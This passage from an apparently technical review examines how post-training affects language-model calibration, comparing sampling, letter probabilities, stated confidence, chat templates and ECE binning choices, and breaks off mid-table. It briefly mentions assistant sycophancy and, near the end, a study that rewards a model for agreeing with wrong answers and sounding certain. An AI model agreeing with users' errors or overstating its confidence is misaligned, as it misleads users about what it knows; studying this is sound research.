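The paper also explains why pre-training should have this effect. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its favourite answer a 70% share but is right only 60% of the time. Shifting probability away from every wording of that answer, until its share is 60%, would lower the average training penalty by

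$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023$$

per question. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its penalty. It then assumes, with only partial proof, that pre-training finds all the adjustments that are easy to learn.

An adjustment is easy if the model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. To test this, the team trained small LoRA add-ons to predict the answer distributions of five Qwen2.5 base models. Calibration was good where the add-ons predicted well. Where they predicted poorly, mostly when the models reasoned before answering, calibration was also poor. The argument doesn't cover preference tuning, whose loss is not a proper scoring rule, so miscalibration is possible there but not inevitable.

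The paper's comparison of Mistral-7B with its two tuned versions from the Zephyr project also relies on sampled answers. In that comparison, DPO harmed calibration more than SFT did. He and colleagues found the same difference when they measured confidence from the answer letters of models from that project. The two methods are quite different, so their agreement is hard to explain by a fault in either one.

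However, the prompts differed because only the tuned models received explicit formatting instructions in addition to the examples. The paper also predicts different behaviour on tests such as TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions in the training text make wrong answers more likely.

Other sampling results suggest a smaller loss of calibration. In *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested Llama-3.1-70B on sets of 1,000 questions, before and after tuning. They sampled 10 answers to each question and asked GPT-4o mini to rate how well the answers agreed with one another and with the reference answer. ECE worsened only a little, except on TruthfulQA.

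Wang and Holmes contrast this with *Just Ask for Calibration*, whose main tests cover only tuned models. That paper also compares token probabilities before and after tuning, and found that ECE rose by 0.1 to 0.2 on all three datasets. Wang and Holmes suggest that earlier work may have overestimated the harm. However, the two studies also used different models, so the way of measuring confidence may not account for the whole difference. Ten samples also give a noisy estimate of agreement, which can raise the measured error of a model whose answers vary and so narrow the gap between base and tuned models.

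In the same study, Gemma-2-27B often became better calibrated after tuning. On TriviaQA and the science questions in SciQ, its answers seemed to vary about as much as before but were more often right.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested tuned models using both answer letters and sampled answers. Many of the models put nearly all their normalised probability on one letter, though the Mistral models did not. Agreement among ten sampled answers matched accuracy well, so extreme letter probabilities need not mean equally extreme agreement among answers reached through long reasoning. This part of the study left out base models and sampled answers after long reasoning, so it cannot show what tuning did to short answers.

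Tuning can complicate sampling by making a model's answers less varied even when the task calls for variety. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose at random with given probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. They compared 200 responses with the target by total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Averaged over five such tasks, the distance rose after tuning from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. In OLMo 2 it rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

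These tasks have no right answers, so the distances are not calibration errors. But they show that SFT alone can make outputs less varied, which is a reason not to assume from the Zephyr results that SFT is always harmless. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to sample, it almost always gave the same answer, but it could describe the target distribution with an average distance of only 0.03. Agreement between a tuned model's answers may overstate its confidence, because its samples may not reflect all the information it has about uncertainty.

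## Chat formatting and confidence stated by the model

Tuned models remain overconfident when researchers format the prompt as a chat or ask the model how sure it is, although both changes affect how overconfident the models are. The changes address possible objections to the usual calibration tests, most of which read the probability of a single token. Some of these tests use a plain prompt, whereas post-training teaches a model to reply to a user in a chat, so someone who doubts that tuning damages calibration can object that the tuned model is given the wrong input. They can also object that the evaluator should ask the model for its confidence instead.

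### With and without the chat template

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effect of the chat template on six pairs of base and tuned models, using MMLU questions without solved examples. They gave each base model a plain prompt, and tested its tuned counterpart with both that prompt and a chat version of it. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to each answer letter.

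| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, template | Template's share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 16% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 57% |

On average, tuning raised ECE by 13.1 points (0.131) and the template added another 2.7, about a sixth of the total rise. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with tuning and 1.1 with the template.

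The template's share of the rise varies so much mainly because the effect of tuning varies. The template added between 0.002 and 0.049, while tuning added between 0.022 and 0.322. In the two Llama models, the template accounts for about half of the rise, largely because tuning itself added little.

The template's effect also includes a change of wording. The plain prompt introduces "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", while the chat version instructs the model to answer the question. Small changes like this can affect accuracy. When Karmakar and Chatterjee gave ten tuned models four versions of the same MMLU-Pro prompt, the accuracy gap between the best and worst versions ranged from 1.4 to 26 points.

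The figures for single models are also uncertain. Of the 18 accuracies that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report for this experiment, 15 are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests a test of 285 questions, or five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With that many questions, the sampling error of a 70% accuracy is about 2.7 points, the same as the template's average effect. Some of this error cancels because every model answered the same questions, and the template raised ECE in all six models, so the effect is probably real. But the difference between 49% and 57% is too uncertain to support strong conclusions. The large effects of tuning on Qwen3 4B and the Gemma models far exceed this error.

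The paper describes computing ECE and the Brier score over all answer options, but its published figures look like top-answer results, which are usually larger. It reports a Brier score of 0.416 for the tuned Gemma 3 4B at 58% accuracy. If that model put all its probability on its chosen letter, its Brier score would be 0.42 over chosen answers only and 0.21 over all options. No set of letter probabilities at that accuracy could raise the all-option score above 0.36. This discrepancy would not affect the template's share, but it matters to anyone who compares these values with OpenAI's all-option figures for GPT-4.

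In 2023, He and colleagues gave their tuned models plain prompts, which contradicts the claim by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that earlier work used only the chat format. In a smaller test, they also wrapped the MMLU questions in a conversation between a human and an assistant. With five solved examples, accuracy and ECE were about the same with or without this wrapper.

Without examples, the effect of the chat wrapper depended on the answer labels. The tuned models were underconfident with "A" labels and overconfident with "(A)" labels. Because He and colleagues used raw letter probabilities, the underconfidence probably means that the models were less inclined to start a chat reply with a bare letter. Solved examples reduced both errors, but only to the level of the format without the wrapper, where the models were already overconfident. Two studies, three years and several generations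 of models apart, have therefore found that the chat format is not the main source of miscalibration.

### Rewording the question

A tuned model may also react more strongly than its base model to the exact wording of a question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, with 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They sampled 12 answers to each question, either all from the same wording or spread over two to six paraphrases. They measured the model's uncertainty by how widely the answers differed in meaning.

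Cox and colleagues call their metric calibration, but it is AUROC, which measures discrimination:

| | TriviaQA, one wording | TriviaQA, six wordings | Natural Questions, one wording | Natural Questions, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Chat | 0.792 | 0.836 | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Gap | 0.083 | 0.045 | 0.097 | 0.048 |

Paraphrasing hardly helped the base model, but it closed about half of the gap between the base and chat models. The chat model's answers also depended more on the wording. With two paraphrases, differences between wordings made up 38% of the variation in its TriviaQA answers, compared with 34% for the base model. The figure would be about 17% for a model whose answers didn't depend on wording.

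It is unclear whether to call this a measurement effect. The chat model has more information about its own uncertainty than a single wording reveals, so a test with one wording overstates how much tuning destroyed. But sensitivity to wording is itself a change in the model, and a user who asks a question once gets the worse result. The team also sampled both Llama models at a temperature of 0.6, which makes answers agree more often. This may have hurt the chat model's results more if its answers varied less to begin with. Since AUROC does not measure the level of confidence, the experiment cannot show whether paraphrasing would reduce overconfidence.

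### The same answer in another turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked their models directly about confidence, in three ways. P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues, shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and takes the probability of the token "true" as its confidence. The other two methods ask for a percentage or for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the team converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. They asked about each of a question's four options separately.

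This allowed them to run a swap experiment. The team placed the option either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had just given that answer, or in the user's turn together with the question. The option is the same in both cases, so a model that judged it only on its merits would report the same confidence. The table gives the average ECE over the six model pairs, with the base model and the tuned model without a template for comparison:

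| Method | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, answer in assistant's turn | Tuned, answer in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. ECE was higher in all 18 combinations of model and method, and the difference was statistically significant at the 1% level in 15 of them. GPT-5.2's confidence was also higher for answers in its own turn, by 8 to 22 points.

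The team calls this "ownership bias". Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with their users, would instead have made the models more confident in the user's answers. As a remedy that needs no retraining, the team proposes presenting the model's answer as part of a user's message and asking for the confidence there. In 9 of the 18 combinations, this gave the tuned model a lower ECE than its base model.

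The name "ownership bias" is slightly too strong, because the models had not produced these answers. The team inserted every option in turn, including the three wrong ones. The prompts for percentages and phrases also differ in more than the position of the answer. The opening instruction changes, and the question about confidence refers to "your answer" when the answer is in the assistant's turn and "the answer" otherwise. Some of the effect may therefore come from the word "your".

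The bias also cannot explain why the template raised ECE in the answer-letter test, because the evaluator in that test reads the probabilities before the model has given any answer.

The remedy could improve ECE without making confidence more informative. Only one option in four is correct, but when the answers were in the assistant's turn, the models' confidences in a question's four options added up to between 198% and 315% on average. Almost anything that lowers confidence across the board will therefore improve ECE. A model that always answers "25%" has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875. With the answer in the user's turn, the tuned models' average Brier scores were 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases, so only the phrases did better than the constant answer, and only slightly.

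The base Gemma 3 4B has an excellent ECE of 0.021 with P(True), but by the same comparison its confidence was not useful, because its Brier score of 0.188 is no better than giving every answer 25% confidence. Tuning made its calibration much worse, raising its ECE to 0.655, by far the largest increase with this method.

Llama 3.1 70B is a better example of a real loss. With P(True), its base version had an ECE of 0.027 and a Brier score of 0.099. The tuned version had a slightly worse Brier score of 0.103 without a chat template, but 0.183 when the answer was in the assistant's turn. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered the Brier score to 0.116 and the ECE from 0.113 to 0.022. For this model and method, nearly all of the loss depended on the format.

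The results for the remedy are more encouraging in tests with a single proposed answer instead of a list of options, which are closer to how someone would use it. On GSM8K, TruthfulQA and an open-ended version of MMLU, putting the answer in the user's turn lowered average ECE by 0.063 to 0.181, depending on the test and method.

### Asking for confidence in the model's own answer

*Just Ask for Calibration* did much to establish the idea that tuned models should state their confidence. The most widely used models in 2023 did not reveal their token probabilities, so the paper compared stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers. To state its confidence, the model gave its best guess and the probability that this guess was correct in a single reply. The table shows ECE for sampling and then for stated confidence. The paper describes its ECE as using squared gaps, so these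 values are best compared only with one another.

| Tuned model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 → 0.068 | 0.256 → 0.234 | 0.451 → 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.024 | 0.219 → 0.201 | 0.445 → 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.049 | 0.216 → 0.265 | 0.432 → 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.204 | 0.409 → 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 → 0.071 | 0.266 → 0.196 | 0.405 → 0.386 |

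Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of 15 cases. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, reduced the error further, especially on the harder tests. For example, GPT-4's error on SciQ fell to 0.056. The team took this idea from psychologists, who found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

The advantage shrank or reversed when the team let ChatGPT answer first and asked for the probability in a second turn. Its error was 0.131 on TriviaQA, slightly lower than with sampling, and 0.340 on SciQ, considerably higher than with sampling. This fits the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later described, since in the second turn the model is judging an answer it has already given. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling on TriviaQA but was worse at identifying which questions the model would get right.

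The sampling method may also have made the baseline look worse than necessary. The team sampled the Claude models from only the most likely tokens, up to 70% of the total probability, which makes the samples agree more often. They also drew only ten samples, though doubling that number for ChatGPT made no meaningful difference.

These results are often overstated. The paper compares stated confidence with confidence estimated from sampled answers, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite it as evidence that stated confidence is better calibrated than confidence read from logits. The paper also reports stated confidence only for tuned models, so the results don't show whether it is as well calibrated as the base models' confidence.

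Soon after *Just Ask for Calibration*, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) reported less optimistic results. It tested several ways of prompting for confidence and found that models tend to overstate it, possibly because they imitate the way people talk about certainty. According to He and colleagues' summary, agreement between sampled answers generally worked better than stated confidence, the reverse of the earlier finding, and combining the two could improve on either.

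Newer comparisons disagree on whether stated confidence or P(True) performs better. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a better (lower) Brier score for stated confidence in five of six combinations of a tuned model and a test. For gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, the score is 0.120 for stated confidence and 0.244 for P(True). Adding three solved examples made stated confidence slightly better on GSM8K but worse on TriviaQA. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, however, found that P(True) did better than confidence stated as a percentage.

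Part of the reason may be that the methods measure different things. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) compared the stated confidence of three tuned models with the probability they assigned to their answer letter on the same MMLU questions. The two differed by an average of 10 points in Gemma-2-9B, 24 in Mistral-7B and 40 in Llama-3.2-3B, and the rank correlation between them was only 0.18 to 0.33. A result based on letter probabilities is therefore weak evidence about stated confidence, even in the same model.

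### One answer or four

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked both base and tuned models for their confidence. In all six pairs and with every method, the base model had a lower ECE than the tuned model, with or without the tuned model's chat template. They conclude that post-training is the root cause of the miscalibration. Stated percentages were also much less well calibrated than letter probabilities. In tuned models with the template, average ECE was 0.608 for percentages and 0.220 for letter probabilities.

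Some of that second difference comes from the test. Letter probabilities sum to at most 100%, so their average over four options can never exceed 25%, which is also the share of options that are correct. Stated percentages have no such limit, because the model judges each option in a separate prompt. If it states 95% for all four, its ECE is 0.70.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, by contrast, the model stated its confidence only in an answer it had chosen itself. An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a base model states 60% for any answer it sees, that its tuned version states 90%, and that both choose the right option 80% of the time:

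| | Stated confidence | ECE, chosen answer only | ECE, all four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Tuned model | 90% | 0.10 | 0.65 |

The same change in the model halves the error in one test and nearly doubles it in the other. Neither model's confidence helps predict which answers are right.

Real models can come close to this. When Proskurina and colleagues asked for confidence in only the selected answer, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence hardly differed between tests, both before and after tuning. Across their three model pairs, the ECE of stated confidence fell after tuning more often than it rose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence in all four options and found that ECE rose every time.

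The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they appear to. Both are consistent with the idea that tuning raises the confidence models state. Asking about false options is a reasonable test, since a model should assign them low confidence and users ask assistants to check wrong answers. But a rise in ECE over all four options is not good evidence that a model has become worse at stating confidence in its own answer.

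In 6 of the 18 combinations of model and method here, the tuned model had a lower ECE with the template than without it, though one of these differences was only 0.0002. With P(True), this happened for Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen3 models. The largest improvement was in Llama 3.1 8B's stated percentages, whose ECE fell from 0.649 to 0.513. But the template nearly doubled the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentages, from 0.214 to 0.414, which was most of the rise from the base model's 0.173. The template's effect on stated confidence is too inconsistent for a single correction to work across models.

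### Harder questions and replies without a number

The audit by Karmakar and Chatterjee shows that stated confidence can fail badly even when the evaluator asks only about the model's chosen answer. After each answer, they asked five tuned models to state their confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1. On MMLU-Pro, the results were:

| Tuned model | Accuracy | ECE, letter probability | ECE, stated confidence |
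|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the models' letter probabilities on the same questions. Llama-3.2-3B would therefore seem fairly well calibrated if an evaluator used its letter probabilities, but very poorly calibrated if the evaluator asked it to state its confidence as a number.

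On the four easier tests, the difference between the two ECEs was usually near zero or favoured stated confidence. This would be expected if the models state high confidence almost regardless of the question. Adding the gap to the accuracy gives average stated confidences of about 83% to 98% on MMLU-Pro, which would suit a much easier test.

Question difficulty probably explains some of the disagreement with *Just Ask for Calibration*, where errors were also far larger on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA. Its GPT models did at least use less confident phrases on TruthfulQA, but they did not lower their confidence enough. The models in the audit are also much smaller and did not reason at length before stating a number. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, such reasoning improved stated confidence.

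Karmakar and Chatterjee repeated the test with a question that asked for a percentage. All five models remained overconfident on MMLU-Pro, and the gap between stated confidence and accuracy changed by less than 10 points for four of them. For Llama-3.2-3B, the gap fell from 60 points to 32, but that figure comes from a single version of the prompt because too few replies to the other versions contained a number.

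Replies that contain no readable confidence are a separate problem. On SST-2 film reviews, only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies contained a readable confidence after the baseline prompt, compared with 98.8% after a prompt without an explicit instruction. Only the wording of the original question differed, and the request for confidence was the same. With the baseline prompt, asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the share of readable replies from 0.2% to 32.4%.

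If an evaluator drops unreadable replies, the remaining questions may not represent the whole test. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore excluded any combination of model, test and prompt in which fewer than 80% of the replies were readable. The risk is greater when comparing base and tuned models, because a base model has had less training in following requests such as "Reply with only the number". Its measured calibration might then depend on the minority of questions where it complied.

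Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues computed the log-probability of every percentage from 0 to 100, subtracted its log-probability in a neutral prompt without the question, and took the percentage with the highest result. The subtraction corrects for a preference for certain numbers or shorter labels. Because the models don't write freely, no replies are missing, and base and tuned models can be compared on every option. But the method selects the percentage whose probability the question raises by the largest factor, which may not be the percentage the model would write in its own reply.

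## Bins, averages and the choice of calibration metric

Two evaluators can report different calibration errors for the same model, prompt and confidences. They may sort the predictions into different bins, or one may average over the chosen answers while the other averages over every option. These choices can create or hide a small difference between two models, but they cannot easily explain a large rise in overconfidence.

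### How bins hide error

Take 100 invented predictions, half with a confidence of 0.62 and half with 0.78:

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 50 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.10 with the two narrower bins but 0 with the single wide bin, where the underconfidence of one half cancels the overconfidence of the other.

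Splitting a bin can therefore raise the ECE of a given set of predictions but never lower it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, even with unlimited data, the binned error is never higher than the true error. In the worst case, the binned error is zero when the true error is at least 0.49. In practice, an image classifier tested on 25,000 ImageNet photographs had a measured error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

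The worst case requires accuracy to jump up and down as confidence rises. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, argue that accuracy should never fall as confidence rises if a model's training maximises the probability of the correct answers, as pre-training and SFT do. This limits what bins can hide. Within a bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy can vary by no more than the bin's width or the rise in accuracy across it, whichever is larger, and cancellation can hide at most half of that variation. The widths of all the bins add up to at most 1, and so do the rises in accuracy. With M bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, the hidden error is therefore at most

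$$\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{1+1}{2}=\frac{1}{M}$$

or 0.10 with ten bins. The argument is less secure after preference tuning, which has a different training objective.

### How small samples add error

Chance has the opposite effect. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.70. On average 35 of them will be right, but in a particular test it might be 32 or 38. Either result produces a gap of 0.06, and ECE counts both as error. If N predictions fall into M bins of equal size, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of roughly

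$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{M\,v}{N}}$$

where v is the average of p(1 − p) over the confidences p. With v = 0.2, which corresponds to a typical confidence of about 0.72, the values are:

| Questions | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 285 | 0.067 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.036 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.016 |

Roelofs and colleagues measured this bias by simulation. They fitted a distribution of confidences, and a true accuracy for each confidence, to the outputs of ten image classifiers. They therefore knew the true error and could compare it with the estimates from many simulated samples. The upward bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. In another simulation, with evenly spread confidences, reliably detecting a true error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, only errors above 0.10 were reliably detectable. These figures use a root-mean-square version of calibration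 error, so they are only a rough guide for ECE.

Because of this bias, small samples tend to narrow the measured difference in calibration error between a base model and its tuned version. If the tuned model is overconfident by 0.20 in every bin, chance deviations of 0.06 make the gap 0.26 in some bins and 0.14 in others, and the average stays at 0.20. If the base model's true gap is zero in every bin, the same deviations raise its measured error to 0.06, because deviations in either direction count as error.

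The chat-template study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues probably used 285 questions. With so few questions in ten bins, chance could account for much of the base models' ECEs of 0.040 to 0.103, and some of those models might be almost perfectly calibrated.

Using more bins therefore lets cancellation hide less of the calibration error, but it also increases the error added by chance. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample and also depends on the model. They propose starting with one bin and adding more as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Kumar and colleagues recommend an older alternative, which estimates how much error chance contributes in each bin and subtracts it.

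In the simulations, the first method was less biased for models with realistic errors, and the second was less biased for perfectly calibrated models. Comparing a well-calibrated base model with an overconfident tuned model involves both cases, so it would be most careful to report both estimates.

### Where the predictions lie

Most calibration studies use bins of equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. The alternative is to sort the predictions by confidence and put the same number in each bin. The difference matters most when the confidences are crowded together. As *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* points out, neural networks tend to be very confident, so one or two of the equal-width bins often determine most of the ECE.

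The tuned Gemma 3 models that Hu and colleagues tested on GPQA had an average confidence of over 90%, so most of their predictions must lie near 1. With ten equal-width bins, the top bin almost entirely determines such a model's measured calibration. That bin holds so many predictions that chance has little effect on the result, but it treats confidences of 0.91 and 0.999 as the same. A base model with more varied confidences spreads its predictions over more bins, so each bin holds fewer.

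The choice of bins usually matters less for a badly overconfident model. When a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, no underconfidence offsets the overconfidence, so one bin gives the same ECE as fifty. A base model's confidence is close to its accuracy, and it may be slightly overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. Sampling noise and the cancellation of these errors can both noticeably change its ECE.

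The exception is an easy test on which a tuned model is right about 95% of the time. The model might be underconfident when its confidence is 0.91 and overconfident when it is 0.999, and a single top bin would hide both errors by averaging them.

Equal-size bins handle crowding better because they divide the region near 1 into narrow slices. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, they gave less bias than equal-width bins with all three methods that use bins. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* finds that the ranking of recalibration methods depends less on the number of bins (10 to 50) when the bins are of equal size.

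Smooth ECE uses no bins, so a small change in confidence, such as from 0.699 to 0.701, can't move a prediction from one bin to another. In its simplest form, it takes a weighted average of confidence minus correctness around each prediction, giving more weight to predictions with similar confidence, and then averages the absolute values. But the evaluator still has to choose, directly or by a rule, how quickly the weights fall as the difference in confidence grows. With bell-shaped weights of standard deviation 0.05, the 100 predictions at the start of this section have an error of 0.099. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the errors in the two halves mostly cancel and the result is 0.016.

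Roelofs and colleagues tested a different estimator that uses a smoothed density instead of bins. Of the estimators they compared, it had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for realistic ones, probably because its rule for the amount of smoothing did not suit the realistic models' confidences. Removing the bins therefore does not guarantee a better estimate. For language models, the best evidence from a smoothed metric comes from the sampling study *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, where the difference between base and tuned models does not depend on where bins begin and end.

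### The chosen answer or every option

Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.90, splits the remaining 0.10 evenly over three other options and is right 70% of the time. Its top-answer ECE is 0.20. Each of the other options has a probability of about 0.033 but is correct 10% of the time on average, a gap of about 0.067. Averaging over all four options gives

$$\frac{0.20+3\times 0.067}{4}=0.10$$

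so the all-option ECE is half the top-answer ECE. In general, let c be the confidence in the chosen answer, a the accuracy and K the number of options. The other K − 1 options share a probability of 1 − c and are correct in a share 1 − a of the questions, so each has a gap of |c − a|/(K − 1). The average over all K options is

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(|c-a|+(K-1)\,\frac{|c-a|}{K-1}\right)=\frac{2}{K}\,|c-a|$$

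| Options | All-option ECE as a share of top-answer ECE | All-option ECE if top-answer ECE is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 2/5 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1/5 | 0.04 |

The factor is exact only if the model spreads the remaining probability evenly and the chosen answers do not share bins with other options. They sometimes do share bins when confidence is low. For example, if the model gives one option 0.45 and another 0.41, both fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.5, where overconfidence in the first can cancel underconfidence in the second. This is more likely for base models, so an all-option ECE may understate their calibration error.

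Comparing published numbers without this conversion can be misleading. Hu and colleagues report an ECE of 0.451 for the tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, about six times OpenAI's 0.074 for the tuned GPT-4 on four-option questions. But OpenAI's figure covers all options and corresponds to a top-answer ECE of about 0.15, so the real difference is closer to threefold. Similarly, if a model were equally overconfident on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, its all-option ECE would be 60% lower on MMLU-Pro. Comparing a base model with its tuned version on the same test and metric is safer, because the conversion factor applies to both and mostly cancels in the ratio.

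There is still a good reason to look at every option. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that rates a tumour as probably benign but gives a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. A doctor needs that 10% to be reliable too. They therefore define a "marginal" calibration error, which measures the error for each class separately and averages the results. SCE, which Oh and Hwang preferred to ECE, does the same with bins.

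Separating the classes can reverse a ranking by itself. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* compares two ways of correcting an image classifier on ImageNet. Both replace each confidence with the accuracy of similar predictions on other data, but one pools all classes and the other treats each class separately:

| Metric | No correction | Pooled correction | Correction by class |
|---|---|---|---|
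| ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| ECE by class | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

Each correction scores best on the metric that resembles it. The correction by class is worse than no correction when measured by ordinary ECE, but it is the best of the three when the metric also separates the classes.

### Whether the loss survives another metric

Metrics disagree most about models that are nearly equally well calibrated. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* also ranks ten image classifiers with the same architecture by many metrics. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.43 to 0.62 on the photographs of CIFAR-10 and 0.11 to 0.35 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, depending on the type of metric. A correlation of 0 would mean that the rankings are unrelated. Such similar models probably differ little in their true calibration, whereas many of the reported differences between base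 and tuned language models are large.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, compare calibration metrics on tuned language models. Their reliability diagrams for MMLU show that several released tuned models are more overconfident than their base models, but they give no ECE values for that comparison. The numbers they publish come from models they tuned themselves using SFT, with and without label smoothing. Ordinary SFT trains the model to give the next token in the response a probability of 1. Label smoothing, at the strength they used, lowers that target to about 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the whole vocabulary.

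They report ECE and root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so that large gaps count for more. The table shows the results on MMLU with five solved examples, without smoothing and then with it:

| Training data | Model | Accuracy | ECE | RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral-7B | 57.9% → 59.0% | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.120 → 0.104 |
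| Alpaca | Llama 3 8B | 63.8% → 63.6% | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.113 → 0.094 |
| Alpaca | Gemma 2 2B | 52.8% → 53.2% | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.180 → 0.121 |
| Tulu 3 | Mistral-7B | 60.0% → 60.3% | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.105 → 0.071 |
| Tulu 3 | Llama 3 8B | 65.1% → 64.6% | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.080 → 0.061 |
| Tulu 3 | Gemma 2 2B | 53.3% → 53.1% | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.177 → 0.064 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral-7B | 60.2% → 60.2% | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.094 → 0.059 |
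| OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B | 65.4% → 64.6% | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.077 → 0.059 |
| OpenHermes | Gemma 2 2B | 54.1% → 54.2% | 0.353 → 0.016 | 0.180 → 0.063 |

Smoothing lowers both ECE and RMS error in all nine rows, and the two metrics rank the nine models without smoothing in the same order, apart from one tie. But the size of the reduction depends on the metric. For Gemma 2 2B trained on OpenHermes, smoothing cuts ECE by 95% but RMS error by only 65%.

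RMS error can never be lower than ECE when both are computed with the same bins and predictions, but in these two columns it is about half as large for Gemma 2 2B without smoothing. The two metrics must therefore use different bins or sets of predictions, so it is safer to compare the direction of their changes than their values.

The experiment also provides evidence about the cause of overconfidence. The prompt, questions and scoring are the same with and without smoothing, and accuracy differs by at most 1.1 points. Changing only the training target shifted Gemma 2 2B's ECE by more than 0.3 on two of the datasets. The test cannot have produced that difference, but without values for the base models, it is unclear how much ordinary SFT had worsened their calibration.

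Very few studies of tuned models both vary the number of bins and report confidence intervals. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) does both. It tests Qwen3-8B and two further-trained versions of it on 1,000 MMLU questions, using normalised letter probabilities and 11 bins of equal size. One version was trained with SFT on trivia questions, and the other with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using rewards for agreeing with wrong answers and sounding certain.

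| Version | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 |
| After SFT | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 |
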